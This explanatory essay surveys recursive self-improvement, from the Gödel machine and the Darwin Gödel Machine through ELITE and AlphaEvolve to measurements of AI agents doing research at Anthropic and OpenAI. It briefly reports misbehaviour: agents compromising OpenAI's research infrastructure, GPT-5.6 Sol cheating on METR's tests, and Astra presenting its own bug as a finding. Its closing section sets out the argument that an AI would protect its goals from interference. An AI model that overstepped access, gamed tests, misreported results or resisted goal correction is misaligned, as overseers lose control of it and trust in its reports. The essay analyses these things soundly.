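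A machine that keeps its present code also keeps searching, so the right-hand side already includes the value of any better rewrite it would find later. A rewrite that passes is therefore better than waiting for another one. The left-hand side includes the value of any later rewrites that this one would lead to, so Schmidhuber didn't need a second program to improve the improver, or a third to improve the second. In Yudkowsky's terms, this is strong self-improvement with a guarantee, if the axioms are true.

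Suppose a Gödel machine filters junk mail and earns a point for each message it sorts correctly. Its proof searcher finds a faster way to look up the filter's weights that gives the same answers. The proof that this rewrite helps might be fairly short, because the axioms specify what each instruction does and how long it takes. Schmidhuber gives a similar example, in which a rewrite that doubles the speed of part of the proof searcher is clearly worth the moment it takes to install.

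Now suppose the rewrite gives weights to pairs of words. Whether this catches more junk mail depends on the messages people will send next year, which the hardware axioms don't describe. The designers could add an assumption about future mail, but the proof would be only as reliable as that assumption.

### Why proof is out of reach

Gödel also showed that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements without a proof. A Gödel machine has to ignore any improvement it can't prove, however good. This didn't worry Schmidhuber, who argued that if no proof exists, humans can't do much either. But people often adopt improvements without proof, because they can test whether they work.

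The practical obstacle is more serious, because most useful changes to a language-model agent resemble the pairs of words. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tool for running tests, which might help an agent in one setup and confuse it in another, depending on how its model was trained. To prove that the tool helps, a machine would have to work out from billions of weights that nobody can interpret what the model will do on tasks that nobody has written yet. AI systems have become very good at proving theorems, but that helps little until someone can state the problem in axioms.

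The search would also be slow. Schmidhuber's first proof searcher tries out short programs that write proofs, and gives longer programs a smaller share of the time. If the programming language has ten instructions, a program of 20 instructions gets 1/10²⁰ of the time. To run that program for 1,000 steps, the searcher needs about 10²³ steps in total, roughly a sixth of the operations it took to train Chinchilla. A program five instructions longer would need 100,000 times as many. The machine may replace this searcher with a faster one, but only after the original has found the first proof.

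Schmidhuber and his colleagues had already tried testing in the 1990s, when they built learning programs that changed themselves and later undid any changes not followed by faster reward. He considered the Gödel machine much more powerful in theory. But *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) notes that nobody had a feasible version of it until capable language-model agents arrived, and the best-known of these systems went back to testing.

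### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang and colleagues, most of them at the University of British Columbia and the Tokyo company Sakana AI, built a coding agent that edits its own scaffold. They started with a deliberately simple agent that ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 Anthropic model, and had two tools, one for running commands and one that could only display or overwrite whole files. It solved 20% of the tasks sampled from the screened subset of SWE-bench.

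The system then went through these steps 80 times:

1. **It picks a parent.** An archive holds every working agent so far, and the system picks one at random, with better odds for agents that score well and have few children.
2. **It looks for a weakness.** Another model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's code and the record of a task it failed. It proposes one general improvement and writes it up as a request to a programmer.
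3. **The parent edits a copy of itself.** To the agent, this is an ordinary programming task, except that the program is its own scaffold.
4. **The system tests the child.** The child tries ten tasks, then 50 more if it can still edit code. The most promising agents try another 140.
5. **It keeps the child if the child still works.** A child that can edit code goes into the archive even if it scores worse than its parent.

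The odds in the first step follow a formula:

weight = 1 / (1 + e^(−10 × (score − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + number of working children)

The first part rises with the agent's score, and the second falls as the agent has more children. An agent's chance is its weight divided by the total for the archive. Here is an invented archive of three agents:

| Agent | Score | Working children | Weight | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
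| A | 20% | 0 | 0.047 | 20% |
| B | 40% | 1 | 0.134 | 58% |
| C | 50% | 9 | 0.050 | 22% |

C has the best score, but it has already had nine children, so the system is more likely to try B. Even A has a reasonable chance. This matters because a useful change can look bad at first. Two of the best agent's ancestors scored worse than their parents.

The best agent solved 50% of the SWE-bench tasks. It could view part of a file and replace a single passage. It also made several attempts at a task and used another model to pick the best one. Human programmers were already familiar with these methods, but nobody had told the agent to use them.

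In a separate run on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14% to 38% on the 50 exercises used to select agents, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full set. The full-set gain is more trustworthy, because picking the best of many agents on a small sample partly selects for luck.

Some of the improvements carried over to other models. With the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the starting agent solved 19% of the SWE-bench tasks and the evolved one 59.5%. The agent for the Polyglot benchmark was evolved with OpenAI's o3-mini. When Zhang and colleagues ran it with either Claude model, it scored only about one point higher than the starting agent did with the same model.

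The weights, the tests, the model used to find weaknesses, and the rules for choosing parents and keeping children all stayed fixed. Zhang and colleagues suggested that a later version could also rewrite its own training code, but they left this out because training a large model takes a lot of compute. One run on SWE-bench already took two weeks and cost about $22,000.

### Better clues

*A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, from the same year, similarly reported that an agent raised its score from 17% to 53% on another sample of SWE-bench tasks by editing its own code. After that, researchers mostly tried to make each edit produce a larger improvement.

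Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) noticed in *Mendel Gödel Machine* that earlier systems based each edit on a single failure, although their archives held many others. Their system can also show the agent two of its own attempts at different tasks, or its attempt at one task alongside an attempt at the same task by an agent from another branch of the family tree.

Suppose an agent fails a task that relied on its file search, its editing tool, its test runner and its memory. Any of the four could be at fault, so a random guess has a one in four chance of being right. If the agent also fails a second task that used only the editing tool and the memory, and both failures have the same cause, the chance rises to one in two. This comparison needs no new runs because the system has already recorded the second failure. But if the failures have different causes, the comparison can wrongly rule out the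 file search or the test runner.

Liu and colleagues compared their Mendel machine with the Huxley-Gödel Machine, an earlier successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine. Both used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a fairly small open model, and had the same number of edits and test runs. On a sample of Polyglot, the Mendel machine improved from 50.8% to 93.2%, while the Huxley machine reached 77.9%. Without comparisons between branches, the Mendel machine reached only 74.6%. On a sample of 60 SWE-bench tasks, it improved from 68.3% to 78.3%, while the Huxley machine reached 73.3%. That three-task difference could easily be luck. The Polyglot result is more convincing, especially because the evolved scaffold also did better on two tests that were not used to select it.

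### Judging a change by reading it

All these systems need to run many test tasks. In November, *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong and colleagues, 2026) introduced ELITE, which runs no test tasks while it is improving itself. In each of ten rounds, the agent reads its own code and proposes seven improvements. It builds each one separately, starting from the same version of itself. It then reads the results, decides which ideas work together and which conflict or overlap, and writes a new version that combines the ones it selects.

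In one run, for example, one trial version could read the full output of a command, another reported whether the command had succeeded, and the combined version did both.

ELITE automatically checks that each new version can start up, load its parts and get through a short trial of its main functions. These checks show that the program runs, but not that it is any better at programming. Without them, the final agent averaged 52% over three tests, compared with 62.7% for the agent it started from.

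Ren, Rong and colleagues ran ELITE and the two older systems with the same model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and the same starting scaffold. The older systems used 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder version of the test, to guide their changes. The scores are averages over three runs:

| | Start | Darwin | Huxley | ELITE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | 60.0% | 86.7% | 88.3% | 85.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 64.0% | 63.3% | 65.3% | 73.3% |
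| Polyglot | 64.0% | 62.7% | 64.7% | 69.3% |
| Test tasks run during improvement | – | 810 | 800 | 0 |
| Hours | – | 43 | 16 | 5 |
| Cost | – | $45 | $30 | $8 |

The Darwin Gödel Machine gained 27 points on the tasks that guided it and lost about a point on each of the other tests, so most of what it learned seems to have been specific to those tasks. ELITE almost matched it on those tasks and did better on the other tests. A variant of ELITE that ran tests and kept the best of the seven versions showed the same trade-off, scoring 91.7% on SWE-bench Pro but only 62% on Polyglot. Sakana AI mentions that some self-edits in its own work also passed benchmarks and then failed in real use.

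ELITE resembles the seed AI of the early plans more than the systems that rely on tests do. Elisson was supposed to understand its own code and judge new designs by thinking about them, and ELITE does this to a modest extent. But the understanding comes from a language model that ELITE can't change, and ELITE's judgement is far from perfect. In one run that Ren, Rong and colleagues examined closely, two of the five updates it accepted made the agent worse.

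### Code that trains models

Improving the scaffold does not change the model. To improve the model, an AI has to work on the code that trains it. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which Alexander Novikov and colleagues described in 2025, can work on such code. A person supplies a program, marks the parts that AlphaEvolve may change, and writes an automatic test that scores the result. Google's Gemini models then suggest changes, and the system stores good versions and puts some of them into later prompts as examples.

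One of these programs was a kernel used to train Gemini itself. A kernel is a small routine that does the heavy arithmetic on a chip. AlphaEvolve found a better way to divide large matrix multiplications into pieces, which made the kernel 23% faster on average and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. AlphaEvolve took days to do the kind of work that used to take engineers months.

The gap between the two percentages shows why such gains are hard to build on. If the kernel ran at 1.23 times its old speed, its running time fell by about 19%. Since this cut total training time by only 1%, the kernel must have taken up about 5% of training, and even an infinitely fast version would have saved no more than that. If AlphaEvolve could save another 1% with every new generation of Gemini, it would take 69 generations to make training twice as fast. Novikov and colleagues called the gains moderate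 and said they took months to feed into the next version of AlphaEvolve.

AI systems have also changed what training rewards, which can make a model better as well as cheaper. In 2024, Sakana AI and its university partners used a language model to invent ways of training other models to give answers people prefer. The language model wrote code for each idea, then used the test results to try again. The researchers named the best method DiscoPOP. In 2025, Sakana's ShinkaEvolve system wrote a new penalty for training mixture-of-experts models. The penalty stops the network from sending most of the tokens to the same few parts.

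In July 2026, the company Weco extended the rewriting to the agent that writes such code. Its agent AIDE works on machine-learning programs. According to Weco's documentation, the user provides some code and a script that prints a number, such as how much faster the program runs. AIDE then explores a tree of changes, measures each one and builds on those that raise the number. According to the website AI Engineer, the new system, AIDE², adds an outer loop that rewrites AIDE itself and chooses between versions under a fixed budget of evaluations.

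Noqta's *AIDE²* (2026), a blog post from the day after the announcement, reports that eight days of this produced a better agent than two years of tuning by experts. Weco called it the first experimental evidence that recursive self-improvement works. The result is impressive automated engineering, and it matters more than another gain on SWE-bench because AIDE automates part of AI research. But a better research agent is not necessarily better at rewriting research agents. A direct test would be to have the improved AIDE run the outer loop and see whether the next eight days produce a larger gain than the first eight.

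### Does a better agent make better agents?

Every system that edits a scaffold could, in principle, improve at improving. Zhang and colleagues argued that theirs did, since editing a scaffold is itself a programming task, and an agent that programs better should therefore also be better at editing itself. They tested this with a version in which the original agent made every edit, however good the agents in the archive became. They also tried changing how the system chose its parents:

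| | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20% | 14% |
| Full system | 50% | 38% |
| Original agent makes every edit | 39% | 28% |
| Parent is always the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30% |
| No archive, only the latest working agent | 23% | 14% |

The system still gained 19 of the 30 points on SWE-bench when the original agent made every edit. The improved editors account for the other 11. In the full system, 51% of agents could still edit code, compared with 32.5% of those the original agent produced.

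This is some of the best evidence that improving itself can make a system better at further self-improvement, but it isn't strong. The comparison on SWE-bench seems to rest on one run of each version, and the full system cost more than twice as much to run. The archive also mattered more than the improved editors, since the system made hardly any progress without the archive. Most of the gain came from a good search, which would have worked fairly well with an editor that never improved.

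*Huxley-Gödel Machine* casts doubt on the argument that skill at programming carries over into skill at self-improvement. It found a mismatch between how well an agent programs and how much its later versions improve. Suppose one agent scores 50% but its descendants average 45%, while another scores 45% and its descendants average 55%. The Darwin Gödel Machine would favour the first, whereas the Huxley-Gödel Machine would favour the second because it judges an agent by its descendants.

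People came up with the Darwin machine's archive, the Huxley machine's better way to choose parents, and the Mendel machine's better clues for each edit. The agents inside these systems could not have made these improvements to the improvement process, because the outer loop was off limits to them.

Some researchers have started to remove such limits. Ren and colleagues explain in their survey that Gödel Agent can alter its own code while running, and that Live-SWE-Agent makes itself new tools during a task. Hyperagents, a 2026 system, can edit the procedure it uses to modify itself, and *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* reports that this brought gains in more than one field.

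University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026) explains that an agent stops improving once it has learned all it can from a fixed test. The Cambridge researchers and their partners therefore let the tests evolve along with the agents. This removes one limit on improvement but makes progress harder to measure, because scores from different versions of a test may not be comparable.

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a September 2026 survey by Wu, Xu and colleagues, concludes that systems can keep useful changes and, "in limited settings", get better at producing more of them. In their view, no study has yet established self-improvement that reliably accelerates.

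### Levelling off

In most of these experiments, progress slows down. In the ELITE run that Ren, Rong and colleagues examined, the first accepted update raised the score from 60% to 81.7%, and the next four together added only five points. Part of the slowdown is because scores can't go above 100%, so the gains have to shrink eventually. But the run also slowed down when measured by the share of remaining failures removed, which allows for that limit. The first update removed 54% of them, and the next four together removed 27% of what was left.

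ELITE's run with Claude Opus 5.5 had no big early jump. The agent started at 71.7% with a scaffold that people had already refined. The first accepted update removed 6% of the remaining failures, the next two 25%, and the last three about 17%. The early jump in the other run may have come from fixing obvious faults in a very basic scaffold.

*Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* looks at levelling off in more detail. In its experiment, coding agents had four rounds to fix each of 55 real software problems. For the stronger of two models, the average share of tests passed rose by 15.6 points after the first extra round, then by 6.8 and 2.9 points after the next two. But the agent stopped working on each problem once it had solved it, so later rounds contained a larger share of hard problems. The experiment is also only indirect evidence about self-improvement, because the agents were revising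 their answers and not themselves.

The paper also examined 401 sessions of AI-assisted programming at a company. The amount of code changed usually fell over a session, and the later changes were typically about half the size of the earlier ones. The same thing happened in 9,395 sessions from before programmers had AI tools, so the decline doesn't necessarily mean that AI runs out of useful things to do. On average, each change was about 86% as large as the one before in the human sessions, and 77% in the AI ones.

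People tend to write the main part of a program first and then tidy it up. But software kept improving for decades because programmers started new projects and built better tools for them. An AI that levels off within one run might likewise keep improving over many runs, if it can carry its tools forward and find new problems worth solving.

The paper proposes an experiment to test whether a scaffold can keep extending what a model can do. The experiment would keep the weights fixed and add abilities to the scaffold one at a time. The agent would start with no tools, then be able to run tests, then search the code, and finally write and keep its own tools. At each stage, it would attempt the same tasks many times. If it began to solve tasks it had never solved before, the scaffold would have extended what the model can do instead of only making it quicker. If this kept happening during a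 single run in the final stage, it would be the first good sign of open-ended improvement with fixed weights. The researchers did not run the experiment.

For now, a new model can matter more than a rewritten scaffold. *Audit the Scaffold* describes work by Xue and Yang in which a model designed its own improvement process as it went along. This approach beat more rigid methods with a strong model but lost to them with a weaker one.

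Two experiments started from the Darwin Gödel Machine's basic scaffold. In 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 20% of a sample of SWE-bench Verified with it, and 80 rounds of rewriting over two weeks raised that to 50%. In 2026, DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved 64% of another sample before ELITE had rewritten any of the scaffold. The samples differ, so the comparison is rough, but the newer weights seem to have raised the score more than two weeks of self-improvement did.

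## How much AI research does AI do?

New weights come from companies whose researchers now do much of their work through AI agents. Suppose a researcher at one of these companies suspects a model gets sums wrong because its training data is full of badly formatted tables. The researcher explains the idea to an agent in a paragraph. The agent finds the right place in the training code, writes a filter, and trains one small model with the filter and one without. It restarts a job that crashed overnight, then graphs the results and suggests the next experiment. The researcher decides whether to trust the result and whether to use the filter in the next big training run.

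Epoch AI divides AI research into six phases: deciding what to do, designing experiments, building code and datasets, running jobs, analysing results and communicating them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses this scheme to sort what the company's researchers' coding agents produced. Output of every kind grew between January and August. In January most of it was code, and since then technical help and monitoring of training runs have grown noticeably. High-level planning was still a tiny fraction of the output. People at OpenAI set the priorities, judge the results, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a model. For two weeks this summer, they paused reinforcement learning on the newest models meant for release, after agents compromised the company's research infrastructure.

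By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, equivalent to about three agents running all day per employee. Before June, the agents' total running time was less than the staff's total working time. The figure measures hours, not results, so an agent that spends six hours on a hopeless approach counts for more than one that fixes a serious bug in ten minutes.

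### Who writes the code?

The most detailed public figures are in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase in May. Before Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. The true share may be higher, because the company can't trace every line to its author and some of the remaining lines come from other automatic tools.

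But the share of code that AI writes is a poor measure of the share of research it does. Compilers have produced nearly all of the world's machine instructions for decades, yet people don't say that compilers do most of the programming. A better measure is how much of the thinking behind the research AI does.

The typical Anthropic engineer also merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic calls this figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity, not quality. People also ask for code they would previously have done without when it takes less work to produce. In April, for example, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. The fixes were useful, but they saved four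 years of work only if somebody would otherwise have done it.

In March, Anthropic asked 130 people on its research teams how much they produced with Claude Mythos Preview, its best model at the time, compared with using no AI. The median answer was about four times as much. The company expects the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because METR had found that programmers overestimate how much AI helps them.

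In the first half of 2025, METR ran a trial in which 16 experienced developers did 246 tasks in large open-source projects they knew well. Each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI. The slowdown is out of date, because the developers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. The 39-point gap between what they believed and what happened is still a good reason to distrust surveys that ask people how much AI speeds them up.

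METR began a larger trial with newer tools in August 2025 and reported on it in February 2026. Developers from the first trial finished tasks about 18% faster with AI, and new recruits about 4% faster, though both results were consistent with no effect. METR thought the real benefit was probably larger, because some developers refused to take part if they might have to work without AI, and others held back the tasks for which they most wanted it. METR decided to redesign the experiment. Neither trial can test Anthropic's fourfold estimate, which concerns a much later model and a company that has reorganised its work around agents.

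Claude's success rate on the most open-ended programming tasks at Anthropic reached 76% in May, up 50 percentage points in six months. Another copy of Claude judges each session and counts it as a success only if the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing correction. Many of the company's staff thought Claude's code was still worse than human code in late 2025 and about equal by June. By then the agents were producing code faster than people could review it.

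### Fifty-two times faster, or 17 percent

Anthropic runs the same experiment with each new model. It gives the model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast on average. In April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled human researcher needs four to eight hours to make the code four times as fast.

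OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a test that sounds almost identical. An agent gets one data-centre chip and has to train a small language model to a fixed standard in as little time as it can. The score is the share of the original time that it saves:

score = (original time − new time) / original time

GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's best model in July 2026, scored 9.69%. The smaller GPT-5.6 Terra did better, at 14.5%, while the best human solution scored 72.38%. A saving of 72.38% leaves 27.62% of the original time, so the code runs 1/0.2762 times as fast. Converting the scores in this way makes the two tests easier to compare:

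| | Model | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's test | 52 times (Mythos Preview) | 4 times, in four to eight hours |
| OpenAI's test | 1.17 times (Terra) | 3.6 times, the best so far |

On one test a model beats a skilled person by a factor of 13, while on the other the models fall far short of the best human result. The tests involve different models and different human comparisons, one being roughly a day's work by one researcher and the other the best result anyone has achieved. But the starting code probably matters most. If a program is wasteful in three separate ways, and fixing them speeds it up by factors of four, four and three, it ends up 48 times as fast. A well-tuned program has no such easy gains left. Anthropic warns that the size of the speedup depends heavily on the starting code and doesn't carry over to real training runs.

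The code that trains leading models is closer to the well-tuned case. AlphaEvolve's better kernel, for instance, cut Gemini's training time by 1%. Still, Anthropic's models all started from the same code, so the rise from 3 to 52 is strong evidence that they improved a great deal at this kind of work in a year.

### A project run by agents

In April 2026, Anthropic published an experiment in which Claude agents worked from start to finish on the open problem of whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The problem matters because people may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

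The project had a built-in score. The floor was how well the weak supervisor does alone, and the ceiling was how well the strong model does after training on correct answers. A method that uses only the weak supervisor's answers falls somewhere in between:

share of gap recovered = (result − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Two human researchers recovered about 23% of the gap in roughly a week, while the agents recovered 97%. As a hypothetical example, if the gap ran from 60% to 80% accuracy, the researchers would have reached 64.6% and the agents 79.4%.

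The agents proposed hypotheses, tested them and shared their findings with one another. They worked for a combined 800 hours and used about $18,000 of compute, or $22.50 per hour. That is about ten times the 80 hours two people would work in a forty-hour week. The extra time hardly counts against the agents, because a company can run many agents at once but can't easily hire twenty researchers for a week.

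The more serious limits are that people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, and that the result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells. A reliable score lets agents try many ideas and keep whatever raises it, but some of those ideas may work only in that setup. Most of the Darwin Gödel Machine's gains likewise disappeared on other tests. Even where AI research has a score, measuring it may take a very expensive training run.

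### Choosing the next step

Anthropic has also tried to measure research judgement. It looked through sessions from early 2026 in which its researchers used Claude to investigate open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. In 129 cases it found a moment where the researcher had taken a detour before returning to a productive path. It showed various models only the work up to that moment and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, then compared each model's suggestion with what the researcher did.

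Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, had the better suggestion 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview 64%. The test uses only moments where the researcher chose badly, so a second researcher of equal skill would also win most of these comparisons, and the result doesn't show that Mythos Preview has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers. Anthropic acknowledges that the comparison is uneven. It ran the test again on 127 moments where the researcher had made a strong choice, and the models did better only about 20% of the time.

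Together the two results give a rough idea of when a researcher should let the model decide. If researchers choose badly at a share q of all moments, the model has the better suggestion this often:

0.64 × q + 0.20 × (1 − q)

This passes one half when q is about 0.68. On these figures, the model would be the better guide overall only for a researcher who made the wrong choice in more than two-thirds of decisions. The calculation is crude because it treats every choice as clearly good or clearly bad. It also leaves out that people read such suggestions and ignore the poor ones. A model that is often right when its user is wrong can save a lot of time, provided the user can recognize those cases.

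### OpenAI's index

OpenAI combines several tests into a single score for how well a model can do AI research. It calls this the RSI Index, after recursive self-improvement. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), the announcement of that model family, gives these results:

| Test | What the agent has to do | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research debugging | Find and fix real bugs in OpenAI's experiments | 50% | 68.3% |
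| KernelGen 1P | Write fast low-level routines for OpenAI's own chips | 29.3% | 61.1% |
| NanoGPT | Speed up the training of a small language model | 2.65% | 9.69% |
| PostTrainBench Lite | Improve a small open model in five hours | 38.8% | 50.3% |
| RSI Index | | 41.7% | 57.9% |

Sol's index score is 57.9%, but the average of its four scores is 47.3%, so the index must weight them unequally or include something else. OpenAI's announcement did not explain how the index is calculated. The index is useful for comparing one model with the next, but a score of 57.9% doesn't mean that Sol can do 57.9% of AI research.

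The debugging test is probably the closest to ordinary research work. It has 41 bugs that experienced OpenAI researchers took hours or days to solve. Sol's score is equivalent to solving 28 of them. Its successor, GPT-6 Astra, scored 78.05%, equivalent to 32, according to OpenAI. In the test of improving a small model, a score of 100% means matching the version that the model's developers trained to follow instructions. Sol got about halfway there, but OpenAI found that its models often relied on a narrow set of strategies and couldn't yet reliably carry out a full training recipe for different models.

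Sol has also trained a real product, Luna, the smallest model in the GPT-5.6 family. After Luna's pretraining, a researcher gave Sol a short and rather vague prompt to handle the next stage. Sol had to find the right settings, choose the chips, start the training and check that it was running properly. Jason Liu, an OpenAI employee, explained in an update to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* that most of the settings already existed from Sol's own training. Sol adapted them to a smaller model. Liu estimated that the work would otherwise have taken two staff researchers perhaps two extra weeks. Luna scored 41.9% on the RSI Index, well below Sol, so Sol did not produce a better AI researcher than itself.

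### The "research intern"

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had met the goal it set the previous autumn of building an "automated research intern". It defined this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Fortune (2026) pointed out that OpenAI used its own metrics to judge whether it had met the goal. OpenAI's next goal is to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

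The evidence that OpenAI published alongside the claim is mixed. Agents were succeeding more often at tasks of various lengths, and researchers were each running more experiments than at any time since the company started counting in January 2025. One team stopped holding office hours for people with broken experiments because so few came. But over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention, and the definition refers to longer tasks. The number of experiments also rose partly because OpenAI had much more compute. The claim seems fair if "under human direction" allows for a good deal of steering, which real interns also need.

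None of these models reaches the level OpenAI calls "High" for self-improvement. The 2025 version of its safety framework defines that level as roughly the effect of giving every researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant. So by OpenAI's standards, Astra is as useful as an intern but less useful than an experienced engineer.

Outside evaluators have found it increasingly hard to check such claims. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. This rose from about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024 to twelve hours for Claude Opus 4.6 two years later. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated so often that discarding those attempts left very little data. The estimate was 71 hours, with a range from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not treat any of these numbers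 as a robust measurement. It concluded from other test results and the long-term trend that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research.

### Work without an answer key

In October, Epoch AI gave six AI models eleven tasks that its own staff do, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Epoch studies trends in AI and does not build models, so these tasks are closer to the analysis and writing around AI research than to the engineering. People graded the output by the standard that Epoch applies to its employees, and a score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task over to AI.

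The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) argues that this is still a failure, because an editor would have rejected or revised every piece if a person had submitted it. The missing 35% may also contain the hardest parts. For example, the models were good at listing promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments someone could run.

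One of Astra's mistakes shows why this matters for research. In a pilot experiment on other models, it set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. An automatic check that the program ran, or that the graph matched the data, would not have caught the mistake. An agent that makes this mistake in the middle of a long project can spend the rest of the project investigating a false finding.

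Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that, again, none of six models met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra stayed at 65%, although the two are about equal on Epoch's index of benchmark results. The models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt, and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people, which is a bad sign for any process in which a model judges its own results.

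These results fit Anthropic's and OpenAI's better than they first appear to. The impressive figures come mostly from tasks with a test or a score, such as speeding up code, fixing bugs and recovering a gap, while the weak ones come from choosing a direction and judging whether a result is real. Epoch's standard is also stricter, because a draft that is 82% right can save its user hours and still fail to meet it. But AI is becoming reliable at more tasks. Epoch had to drop one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its own work.

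### Where does this fall on Yudkowsky's scale?

LOGI describes four epochs, from the first, in which the AI only tunes its programmers' work, to the fourth, in which it makes the same kinds of improvement as they do but they remain ahead. The 2026 systems belong near the start of the fourth. Agents write most of the code at Anthropic and fix bugs that took OpenAI's researchers days, and in the weak-supervision project they came up with their own methods. In choosing what to work on, the systems are still closer to the third epoch, where progress comes almost entirely from people.

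The scale fits poorly in some places. Yudkowsky gave several reasons for programmers staying ahead in the fourth epoch, but only their greater skill still applies, and mainly in matters of judgement. Today's agents are fast and already work about three times as many hours as OpenAI's research staff. The scale also leaves out compute, which can improve a model regardless of who writes the code.

A larger problem is that LOGI describes an AI improving itself, while the improvements current agents make go mostly into the next model. These agents also understand little of their own weights, so they have reached much of the fourth epoch without finishing the second, in which the AI understands some of its components.

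The Plan accurately predicted that AI would first prove useful as a programming tool. Anthropic and OpenAI both sell coding agents to programmers and use the same agents in their own research. As Yudkowsky expected, AI's skill at repairing other people's programs has also carried over to training code. When a routine upgrade at Anthropic began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer asked Claude to investigate, with very little explanation. In about two hours, Claude traced the crashes to an obscure debugging flag and confirmed a fix, which would normally have taken two or three days.

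AI has not reached the Plan's next stage, which is understanding its own design. Claude can get the training jobs running again, but neither Claude nor the engineer can explain what most of the weights being trained do.

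## Would a self-improving AI keep its goals?

An AI that helps train its successor also influences what the successor will try to do. Yudkowsky worked on an early form of this problem, in which the AI could read and edit its own goals. He expected such an AI to keep its goals each time it rewrote itself, so its programmers would have to get them right before it started.

Yudkowsky's longest early treatment of the question is *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001). A Friendly AI, in his sense, benefits people and doesn't harm them, however far it advances beyond the human level. Yudkowsky thought a single seed AI would most likely improve extremely fast and gain "nearly absolute physical power over our world". He therefore wanted its designers to be cautious in the way engineers are. A cautious engineer plans a new toll bridge for ten times the expected number of drivers, most of them in fifteen-ton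 trucks, whereas a cautious accountant assumes that only half the expected number will use it. By the engineer's standard, Friendliness had to survive drastic changes in the AI's intelligence, design and philosophy.

Yudkowsky was nearly certain that the programmers would make errors, so he thought the main task was to build an AI that would try to find and correct them. He did not want programmers to give it a fixed list of rules. In one of his examples, two political parties fight over which side of the road people should drive on, although both want fewer accidents. An AI with the goal of reducing accidents could change sides when it learned more, but one with the goal of keeping cars on the left would be stuck with one party's mistake.

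### Why keep a goal?

The argument that an AI would preserve its goals has five steps:

1. The AI chooses actions by predicting their results and judging those results by its present goals.
2. Changing its own goals is one of the actions it can take.
3. A future version with different goals would do different things, usually with worse results by the standard of the present goals.
4. The AI therefore leaves its goals alone and protects them from interference.
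5. If the first AI to improve itself becomes far more powerful than anyone else, the goals it started with determine the future.

Yudkowsky later illustrated the middle steps with a pill that would make Gandhi want to kill people. Gandhi would refuse the pill because he can foresee that he would kill people after taking it, and he doesn't want that now.

*The basic AI drives* (Omohundro, 2008) extended the argument to almost all sufficiently advanced AI systems. In *AGI-08 Talk*, a transcript he published in 2009, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro said that it made no difference whether engineers built a system from neural networks, theorem provers or anything else. Even a chess robot, he said, would try to protect its goal of playing chess. If its programmers had left that goal implicit in a complicated algorithm, the robot would try to state it clearly so that later versions could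 not misread it.

Omohundro allowed three exceptions. A goal might refer to itself, for instance by rewarding the AI for having a different goal stored in its memory. A goal might take up so much memory that the AI deleted parts it never expected to use. The AI might also gain from a commitment. For example, if it adopted a real desire for revenge and showed this to its rivals, they would be less likely to attack it. He considered the first two unlikely in practice.

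The argument still allows that an AI might risk its goals if the gain were large and a failure would make it useless rather than harmful. Suppose an AI that wants to cure patients cures 100 a day. An upgrade would let it cure 1,000 a day if its goal survived, but otherwise the new version would cure nobody. The upgrade is worth taking if the goal has more than a 10% chance of surviving, because the expected number of cures is then above 100 a day. If a version with the wrong goal would instead harm 1,000 people a day, and each harm cancels one cure, the chance has to exceed 55%.

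It also has to know roughly what p is, and that turns out to be difficult even for an AI made of readable code.

### Trusting another agent's proofs

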